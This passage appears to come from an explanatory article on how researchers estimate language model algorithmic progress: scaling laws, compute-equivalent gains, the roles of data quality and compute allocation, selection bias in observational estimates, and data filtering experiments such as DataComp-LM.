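# Data quality and compute allocation in estimates of language model algorithmic progress

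## What a compute-equivalent gain measures

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve, and the computation this takes is expensive. Since the early 2010s, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Researchers usually call this fall algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly rate, such as needing a third as much computation each year for the same result. Forecasters use the rate to estimate when AI systems will reach a given ability, how soon a poorer developer can catch up with a richer one, and whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own improvement.

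The compute savings called algorithmic progress come only partly from better algorithms. They also come from better training text and from a better division of compute between the size of the model and the amount of text. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes, and the answer affects what the yearly rate implies about the future.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and N is how many it has. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. GPT-3, a well-known OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes, and a common approximation is

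$$C = 6ND$$

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about 4N more. For GPT-3 the formula gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the approximation with a detailed count of operations for six models and found that they agreed to within about 10 percent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them.

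Since C depends on the product of N and D, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to train a larger model on fewer tokens.

Loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts text. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent on the right token.

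A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from N and D, or from C alone. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of each quantity when the others do not limit it. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Their exponent for compute is smaller, about 0.05, so doubling compute reduces the loss by a little over 3 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times more compute, if the formula held that far.

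Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form that most later work on algorithmic progress starts from:

$$L = E_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E₀ is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. (It is usually written E, and the subscript here distinguishes it from research effort.) The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

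The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published fit their own data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and traced the misfit to a fitting routine that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed values. Their corrected version is

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

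For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. Nearly all of this loss is irreducible, and scaling can reduce only the remaining 0.16.

The five constants describe one family of models trained on one body of text. A different architecture or cleaner text would change the constants, which is how savings in compute arise.

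### From loss to compute

Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 25. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is 100/25 = 4.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one under the old method and one under the new. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance. Davidson and colleagues had in mind techniques that developers apply after the main training run, but the definition works for any change.

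They convert gains to compute because raw scores are not directly comparable. Ten points on a mathematics test and a slightly lower loss have no common unit, but both can be expressed as the compute needed to achieve them. Large advances also look tiny when measured in loss. In the corrected scaling law above, quadrupling the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model, by doubling both parameters and tokens, lowers the predicted loss from about 1.97 to about 1.94. A new method that lowers the loss by 0.03 at that scale is therefore equivalent to quadrupling the compute.

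Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. The 25 units used with the new method count as 100 units of effective compute, because the old method would have needed 100.

Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so each one's share of the total has to be measured on a logarithmic scale, where they add. A gain of 4 followed by a gain of 2 makes a gain of 8, or three doublings. The first step contributes two of those doublings, so it accounts for two-thirds of the total. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* to divide historical progress between better methods and physical compute. They extrapolate that between 2014 and 2023 better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold, and physical compute accounts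 for roughly three-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They warn that the 22,000 figure is a naive extrapolation and that no pair of models in their dataset shows a saving that large.

A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text was equivalent to about 5 times more training compute when measured on science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times more when measured on mathematics benchmarks.

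A compute-equivalent gain can also be scale-dependent. If loss under the old and the new method falls along parallel curves, the gain is the same at every compute level. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. Anson Ho's essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives an example from the 2025 study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The advantage of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, over the older LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An estimate of the transformer's gain is therefore incomplete without a compute level.

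### One number, several causes

The definition does not specify why the required compute fell. The gain of 4 in the example could come from a new architecture that makes better use of every parameter. It could also come from the same architecture trained on a cleaner corpus (the text on which the model trains). If the old method had put too much of its compute into parameters, the gain could even come from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens, with the architecture and corpus unchanged.

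All three have happened. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The cleaned scientific text is a change of data. Changing the ratio of tokens to parameters requires no new architecture or text. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching from the ratio rule of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

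The model recipe is the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the initialization and the training settings. A data gain is the compute-equivalent gain from changing the corpus while keeping the recipe fixed. An allocation gain comes from dividing the same compute differently between N and D. An allocation is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget.

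Davidson and colleagues require both models in the comparison to be compute-optimal. Taken strictly, this rules out allocation gains, since a method that allocates compute badly is no longer a fair baseline. Historical comparisons seldom meet the requirement, because they use models as their developers trained them. The same problem arose in earlier work on image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. But part of that gain reflects wasted compute in the baseline, because AlexNet's developers had trained it for longer than its accuracy required. Hernandez and Brown note that the figure would have been 30-fold if training had stopped after 62 passes through the data.

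### How fast, and under what name

Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law with a time trend to about 230 language models. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year. Most later estimates of this factor are higher. Anson Ho's essay collects them from three 2025 studies, one by Ho and other colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

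| Estimate | Central rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated on updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and other colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and other colleagues (2025), simpler regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
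| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The table's estimates of 3 and 10 differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long initial run on general text, while Ho's guess of 10 is meant to include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Even allowing for this difference, the intervals are wide enough to leave the rate uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but thinks "several times a year" is probably right.

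In the same essay, Ho, joint first author of a paper with "algorithmic progress" in its title, calls the term a misnomer. As a sanity check, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. A gain of 10 times a year over that period implies a million-fold saving in compute, yet the two models are not very different as algorithms. Ho suggests that most of the saving may come from better data, and that much of the rest may come from a few scale-dependent changes whose value rose as developers used more compute. He is not sure that the numbers add up for either explanation.

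The meaning of "algorithmic progress" has shifted. In 2024, Epoch AI's summary of the study by Ho and colleagues defined it as better architectures, optimizers and "other algorithmic innovations", although the researchers acknowledge in the paper that the compute savings they measured include improvements in data quality. By 2026, Epoch AI's page on the subject, *AI software progress*, listed algorithms, data quality and training techniques together as sources of compute efficiency. "Software progress" is the better term for the total because it covers all reductions over time in the compute needed for fixed performance, whatever the cause, and leaves "algorithmic" for the part due to algorithms.

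### Returns to research

People often look to the yearly rate for a forecast of what more research would bring. The quantity for this is the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of compute efficiency that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Effort usually means researchers or spending on them, added up over time. For example, r is 1 if doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

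The value 1 matters because of a possible feedback loop. Imagine that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Each gain in efficiency then lets the same chips supply more research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the threshold in these terms: above 1, each doubling of research effort buys more than enough efficiency to pay for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. Below 1 it buys less than the next round costs, and growth slows. (Strictly, the loop runs on efficiency in using trained models. Most published estimates of r rely on training efficiency as a stand-in. Tadepalli also sets a separate condition on how fast AI systems become able to do further kinds of research task.)

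Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the other published estimates also fall on both sides of 1. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent.

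r is so close to the threshold that a change in what is counted in the rate could move it to the other side. Tadepalli expects each further improvement to need more research than the last, because AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli's examples are a data gain, removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and an allocation gain, correcting the balance between model size and training data.

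## How statistical estimates absorb data quality and compute allocation

Every rate in the table above comes from observational data. Researchers collect results from models that developers have already trained and look for a trend in the compute needed to reach a given performance. They don't vary one factor at a time, so the trend includes every cause of improvement that the equation omits. None of the equations includes the quality of the training text. Some include N and D separately while others include only total compute, so they treat gains from better compute allocation differently.

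### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models with published or newly measured results on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, two sets of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older set of mostly newspaper text. About 231 of the models had the publication date, parameter count, training dataset size, and test perplexity that the analysis needs. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4.

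The analysis starts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets parameters and tokens gain value over time. A parameter in a 2020 model may do the work of several parameters in a 2014 model, and the same may hold for tokens. If Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year, effective parameters and effective data are

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

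Putting these into the scaling law gives

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

where t is the number of years since Y₀, g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β. The irreducible loss E₀ is missing because the data hardly constrain it. A and B take different values for each test set, and the other coefficients are common to all three. Ho and colleagues chose this version from about 90 by cross-validation, which means fitting the equation with one model left out and then predicting that model's loss.

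A quantity that grows at rate g doubles in ln 2/g years. The doubling times for effective parameters and effective data are therefore

$$T_N = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} \ln 2, \qquad T_D = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}} \ln 2$$

Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute is

$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

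The fitted values are 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_year. With these values, effective parameters grow by about 6 percent a year and double in about 12 years, while effective data grow at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year and double in about 9 months. Together, these rates make effective compute double in a little under 9 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median from refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the dataset.

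This total is fairly robust. Adding an irreducible loss changes it to 8.8 months. Ho and colleagues also computed it without the formula for T_C, by finding how many years of progress would lower the loss as much as doubling a compute-optimal budget does, and got 8.6 months. Together, the ten versions that predict best give a median of 7.8 months, but the 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

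### Better text or better use of text

D counts tokens but does not measure their quality. If a developer cleans a corpus so that each token is worth two of the old ones, the data term becomes B/(2D)^β. The term changes in the same way if a developer keeps the old corpus but finds a training method that learns twice as much from each token. If q is the quality of the corpus and a is the efficiency of the algorithm, the loss depends on q and a only through the product qaD. Data from more models of the same kind would make the estimate of the product more precise but would never separate q from a, a limitation that Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

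The training corpus can have a large effect on perplexity on these test sets. Ho and colleagues cite a reimplementation of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3-style model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText, which is drawn from Wikipedia, from 8.27 to 5.59. In their main estimate, an average year of progress cuts perplexity by about 10 percent, so this one change had the same effect as more than three and a half years of progress. They expect the effect to distort results for only a few models in the dataset, such as GPT-2, which came after the move to large-scale pre-training but before developers routinely included Wikipedia.

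A cleaner corpus might also change how quickly loss falls with model size, and part of the gain from better data would then appear as parameter efficiency instead of in the data term. The year trends include other changes too. For example, newer models read longer stretches of text before each prediction, which lowers perplexity. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this lowered loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress did.

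### An unstable division

After fitting the equation, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models into four parts. This method from game theory averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The starting model in the first two rows is a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time.

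| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3, data efficiency accounts for 16.8 percent of the improvement and parameter efficiency for 2.1 percent, so almost nine-tenths of the efficiency gain is on the data side. Data efficiency here includes algorithms that use data better as well as better text, so the split doesn't by itself show that most software progress comes from better data.

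The column is also unreliable as a measure of the two together. Neither α_year nor β_year differs from zero at the usual level of statistical significance. Across the resampled fits, those with less progress in parameters have more progress in data, and only the combined effect is consistently positive. In a version with a separate factor for the transformer, the central estimate of α_year is negative, which would mean that parameters became less useful over time.

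In cross-validation, the chosen equation predicts left-out models with a mean squared error of 0.0486. The error is 0.0487 for a version with no progress in parameter efficiency and 0.0493 for one with no progress in data efficiency. Versions without any progress do clearly worse, at about 0.063. The data therefore show that something improved, but they barely distinguish progress entirely in data efficiency from progress entirely in parameter efficiency.

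In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called this division "pretty weak evidence" for the importance of data. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameter efficiency, while the overall rate changed much less.

### Two models from one technology

Allocation gains are different because N and D are both in the equation. For example, two developers could use the same architecture and corpus, so that the corrected scaling law from the previous section applies to both with the same five constants. The first developer trains an oversized model on too few tokens. Two years later, the second trains a model with a nearly compute-optimal balance of parameters and tokens and reaches the same loss.

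| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 18 billion |
| Tokens | 100 billion | 360 billion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Total loss | 2.07 | 2.07 |

An analyst who knows each model's parameter count N and token count D can predict both losses from the scaling law alone. The later model's smaller parameter count raises its loss, and its additional tokens lower it again. Adding the date doesn't improve the prediction, so the year coefficients and the estimated rate of progress are both zero.

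An analyst who knows only total compute and the date sees the same loss reached with about a third of the compute two years later. The analyst therefore estimates a 3.1-fold gain over the two years, or about 1.8 times a year. The saving is real and meets the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, but it came entirely from how the compute was allocated.

By this reasoning, the rate in Ho and colleagues should include gains from better data and, because of the form of the equation, leave out gains from better compute allocation. Ho and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They present the switch from the ratio rule of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues as an example of algorithmic progress, and calculate its value separately.

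As a robustness check, Ho and colleagues also fitted an equation that used total compute in place of parameter count and dataset size. It gave much faster progress, with the required compute halving every 1 to 5 months. They discarded it because the ratio of parameters to data in their dataset spans more than five orders of magnitude, and an equation with only total compute would predict the same performance for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as for one with 10¹² of each. Its prediction error was 0.72, against about 0.05 for the others. The faster rate does not measure the gain from better allocation. The fit put the effect of compute close to zero, and the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that effect, so it would be high whatever happened to allocation.

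The equation also keeps allocation gains out of the year trend only if it weighs parameters against tokens correctly, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Its exponents, 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, are far below the 0.35 and 0.37 of the corrected scaling law. Between the two models above, N falls 11-fold, which raises the parameter term by 18 percent, while the data term falls by only 5 percent. The equation therefore predicts a worse loss for the later model unless the data term is more than about three and a half times as large as the parameter term. In the fit, the two terms start out at similar sizes, 2.5 and 2.2. The later model's unexpectedly good loss would then count as progress, and the year trend would include an allocation gain. Ho and colleagues caution that their coefficients are not reliable enough to guide compute-optimal scaling.

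Another difficulty is that they measure D as the size of the dataset. A developer who trains for several passes over the same text lowers the loss without increasing D, so the improvement looks like data efficiency. When they instead count every token seen and drop models with an unknown number of passes, the doubling time falls to 3.5 months. When they keep those models and assume one pass, it is 9.1 months. Both intervals overlap the main estimate, but the central value changes considerably.

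The regression is designed to exclude gains from better compute allocation, but its fitted exponents probably capture some of them, and nobody has measured how much.

### What the other estimators take in

A simpler approach, which needs no scaling law, is to pick a level of performance, find the first model to reach it and the later models that reach it with less compute, and fit a line through the falling compute. Everything that reduces compute affects the slope, including changes in architecture, corpus and allocation, and so does any waste in the first model. Ho and colleagues used this approach as a check and found that required compute halved every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and every 6.9 months at the level of Gopher, all large transformers from 2019 to 2021. The choice of reference model affects the result more than the choice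 of method does, which makes it hard to infer the allocation gain from the gap between these figures and the regression's 8.4 months, as one could in principle. Scher's 2025 estimate uses the same approach.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed the models and the benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related the score to training compute:

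$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because the models within each family share the same algorithms and data. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

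This equation doesn't include N or D, so b combines the effects of data quality, allocation and some post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to remove one kind of data gain by excluding distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because C leaves out the larger model's compute. They acknowledge that developers often do not disclose distillation, and that many recent models probably trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text. When they included the known distilled models, which also added a fourth model family for estimating k, the estimate fell from a factor of 6 a year to a factor of 5.

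Data selection can also affect estimates based on benchmarks, because developers can choose training text that resembles the questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared capability on benchmarks that leading developers report with capability on those they do not. The difference was 0.12 units, which was not statistically significant, while yearly progress at the frontier was 0.55 units. This is evidence against a large effect from selective targeting, but the comparison would not detect the effect of text that improves a model on every benchmark.

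The result depends heavily on k, because halving k squares the yearly factor. LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a yearly factor of about 20, while the two older families give 4 and 5. Estimating k from all models at once gives 0.22 and a yearly factor of about 3, but this k is too high because newer models have better software as well as more compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives a yearly factor of 20, and the threshold approach gives factors from 2 to 400, depending on the capability level.

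Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability differently, using the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, and they estimate algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year. Like b, their factor includes anything that raises performance at a given total compute, such as better data. It also includes allocation gains if the balance of N and D improved over the years. Whitfill and colleagues think that leading developers kept this balance closer to constant than the Llama family did, but they present this as a plausible assumption and do not test it.

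They also point out that a slope estimated within one model family mixes the benefit of more compute with the benefit of better allocation. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same corpus, so the larger models have more parameters but no more data. The smallest model has far more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, and the balance improves as the models grow. If the corpus has 15 trillion tokens, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raises compute about 50-fold. Under the corrected scaling law, compute-optimal training would need about a 260-fold increase in compute for the same fall in loss.

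Whitfill and colleagues correct for this by replacing each model's compute with the amount an optimally balanced model would need to reach the same loss. With the correction, a single slope across their two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, explains 94.9 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon, up from 90.6 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues make no such correction. If the calculation for loss carries over to their capability score, their k for LLaMA 3.1 is too high, and their estimate of that family's rate of progress, though already rapid, is too low. In a compute-only estimate, better balance among leading developers raises b and therefore the estimated rate, while balance that improves with size inside a family raises k and lowers the rate.

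| Estimator | Central result | Data gains | Allocation gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, N and D separate | 3× a year | Included | Excluded if the fitted exponents are right, partly included otherwise |
| Ho and colleagues, total compute only (discarded) | Halving in 1 to 5 months | Included | Included |
| Ho and colleagues, compute to reach a threshold | Halving in 6 to 15 months | Included | Included |
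| Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability score | 6× a year | Included, except known distillation | Included in b, but can also distort k |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon | 3.5× a year | Included | Included if the balance improved over time |

The differences between these rates do not measure any one gain, because the estimators use different performance tests, periods and sets of models, and also treat N and D differently.

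### When better developers choose different amounts of data

All of these methods compare developers who made their own choices about data and compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues. The two companies may simply have had different software at the same time. A threshold estimate that treated the difference as a month of progress would give an efficiency gain of 5¹² times a year, or about 240 million times.

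The equation in the 2024 study has no room for such differences, since it gives every model published on the same date the same software quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what follows. He adds a term ε to the growth of effective data, standing for how far a developer is ahead of or behind the average for its year. To keep the algebra simple he considers only the data term:

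$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

The researcher observes L, D and Y but not ε. If developers with better software also use more data, models with a larger D have a lower loss partly because of their software, but the regression attributes the whole reduction to D. The estimate of β is then too high, so the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. If developers with better software use less data, the bias is reversed and the estimated rate is too high.

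A company with strong data engineering may have both the largest corpus and the best algorithms, while a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model without collecting as much data as its rivals. The quality of a developer's corpus is also part of ε, because the data term does not separate it from algorithms. Careful filtering that leaves a developer with fewer but better tokens pushes towards an overestimate.

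Whitfill simulated the bias using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with the true growth rate set to 45 percent a year. The average estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that these magnitudes depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

Whitfill offers a comparison of exponents as a hint of the real direction. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. Substituting the experimental value divides the growth rate of effective data by about nine, so progress on the data side would fall from about 2.5 times a year to about 1.1. Anson Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

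The factor-of-nine correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of compute in their data. Another possible explanation is that the 2024 model omits an irreducible loss. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss that scaling can remove, while the 2024 exponent describes the whole loss, which falls much more slowly in percentage terms. β_year in the 2024 study is too small for the same reason, so replacing β alone, as the calculation does, exaggerates the correction. Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing irreducible loss because adding one hardly changed their exponents. However, that fit estimated the irreducible loss on WikiText-103 at about zero, so it was a weak test of the explanation.

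The general objection does not depend on the factor of nine, and Whitfill applies it to almost all observational estimates. Estimating k within a model family avoids part of the problem because software is nearly constant within a family, but the trend in b still depends on which developers reach the frontier and how much compute they use. To address this, he prefers an experiment in which the researcher assigns the compute or the algorithm.

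Whitfill also found a bug in the 2024 study's code, but it changed the numbers very little, according to Anson Ho's essay. Recalculating on updated data had a larger effect, widening the 95 percent interval from the equivalent of about 1.8–6.3 times a year to 1.5–64 times a year.

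## How better training data saves compute

Language models train mostly on text from the web. A raw web page contains menus, cookie notices and advertisements as well as its main text, and training on a token from a cookie notice takes the same 6N operations as training on a token from a textbook. Data processing saves compute by raising the share of tokens from which the model learns something useful.

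To measure the saving, researchers have to change only the corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a standard experiment for this in *DataComp-LM*. They gathered a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixed N, D and the model recipe at each of five scales. The smallest models have 412 million parameters and train on 8.2 billion tokens (2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The largest have 6.9 billion parameters and train on 276 billion tokens (1.1 × 10²² FLOP). Anyone can select text from the pool, train the standard model on it and compare scores. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments themselves.

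Loss is of little use for choosing between corpora. If each model is tested on unseen text from its own corpus, the tests differ, and a model trained on repetitive spam would score very well because spam is easy to predict. Testing every model on the same text favours whichever corpus most resembles that text, as when adding Wikipedia lowered perplexity on WikiText. Researchers therefore compare corpora using downstream tests, in which models answer questions or complete passages. The main score that Li and colleagues use, called CORE, averages 22 such tests and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.96 with scores at 6.9 billion, so small experiments predict the results of larger ones fairly well within this range.

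### From web pages to a corpus

Web pages are written in HTML, the code browsers use to lay out a page, and an extraction program has to find the main text in it. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, which several well-known corpora use. Stricter programs discard more of the menus and other clutter, so fewer training tokens go to waste.

Deduplication then removes copies. The same news story can appear on thousands of pages, and a model learns less from the thousandth copy than from new text. A common method, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, reduces these to a small fingerprint, and deletes documents whose fingerprints nearly match.

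Deduplication does not clearly improve scores on downstream tests. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each. Deduplication left 21 billion unique tokens, so they trained the model on those tokens four times, and deduplication did not improve its scores. But repeating the remaining text brings back some of the duplication, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of deduplication.

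Rule-based filters delete pages with simple signs of low quality, such as very little text or many repeated lines. A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 36.9 on CORE when trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus built with careful text extraction, rule-based filters and deduplication. Models trained on three other public corpora scored between 34.2 and 35.3, although two of those corpora add hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia.

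A trained classifier can make finer distinctions than rules can. Developers give it examples of good text and a random sample of web text, and it learns which words and word pairs distinguish the two. It then scores every document in the pool, and the developers keep those with the highest scores. Li and colleagues got their best results from fastText, a very simple classifier. Their good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms. Keeping the top 10 percent of documents worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent. The choice of examples mattered even more. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 35.7 instead of 41.0.

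Developers also choose the mixture, which is the share of training text that comes from each source. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers. This improved models trained on weakly filtered web text but made models trained on the best-filtered web text worse.

| Change to the corpus (1.4 billion parameters) | CORE before | CORE after |
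|---|---|---|
| Stricter text extraction | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Classifier filter added to RefinedWeb's rules | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Curated sources added to C4, a weakly filtered web corpus | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Curated sources added to classifier-filtered web text | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The last two rows show that the gains from separate data improvements do not simply multiply. Good filtering seems to capture much of what curated sources would have added. Adding code can extend a limited supply of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that Python code could make up half of training tokens without lowering scores on natural-language tasks.

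In synthetic rewriting, a language model rephrases existing documents. The corpus Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rephrased web text. A model rewrote the lowest-quality pages once and the highest-quality pages in five different styles. This increases the share of good text without repeating it word for word.

There is little direct evidence of how much compute rewriting saves. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 64.9 percent on ten tests when the data was unfiltered Nemotron-CC and 63.3 percent when it was a version of RefinedWeb. The two corpora differ in deduplication and other processing as well as in rewriting, and the researchers removed test questions only from the RefinedWeb version, so the difference in scores does not isolate the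 effect of rewriting.

### From test scores to compute

Some of these results can be converted into compute savings. Li and colleagues trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on their final corpus, DCLM-Baseline, and on FineWeb-Edu, which other researchers filtered for educational value. The model scored 44.1 on CORE with 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and 41.9 with twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 38.3 with DCLM-Baseline and 37.3 with FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-Baseline therefore gave better results with half the compute, which implies a data gain of more than 2 over another filtered corpus.

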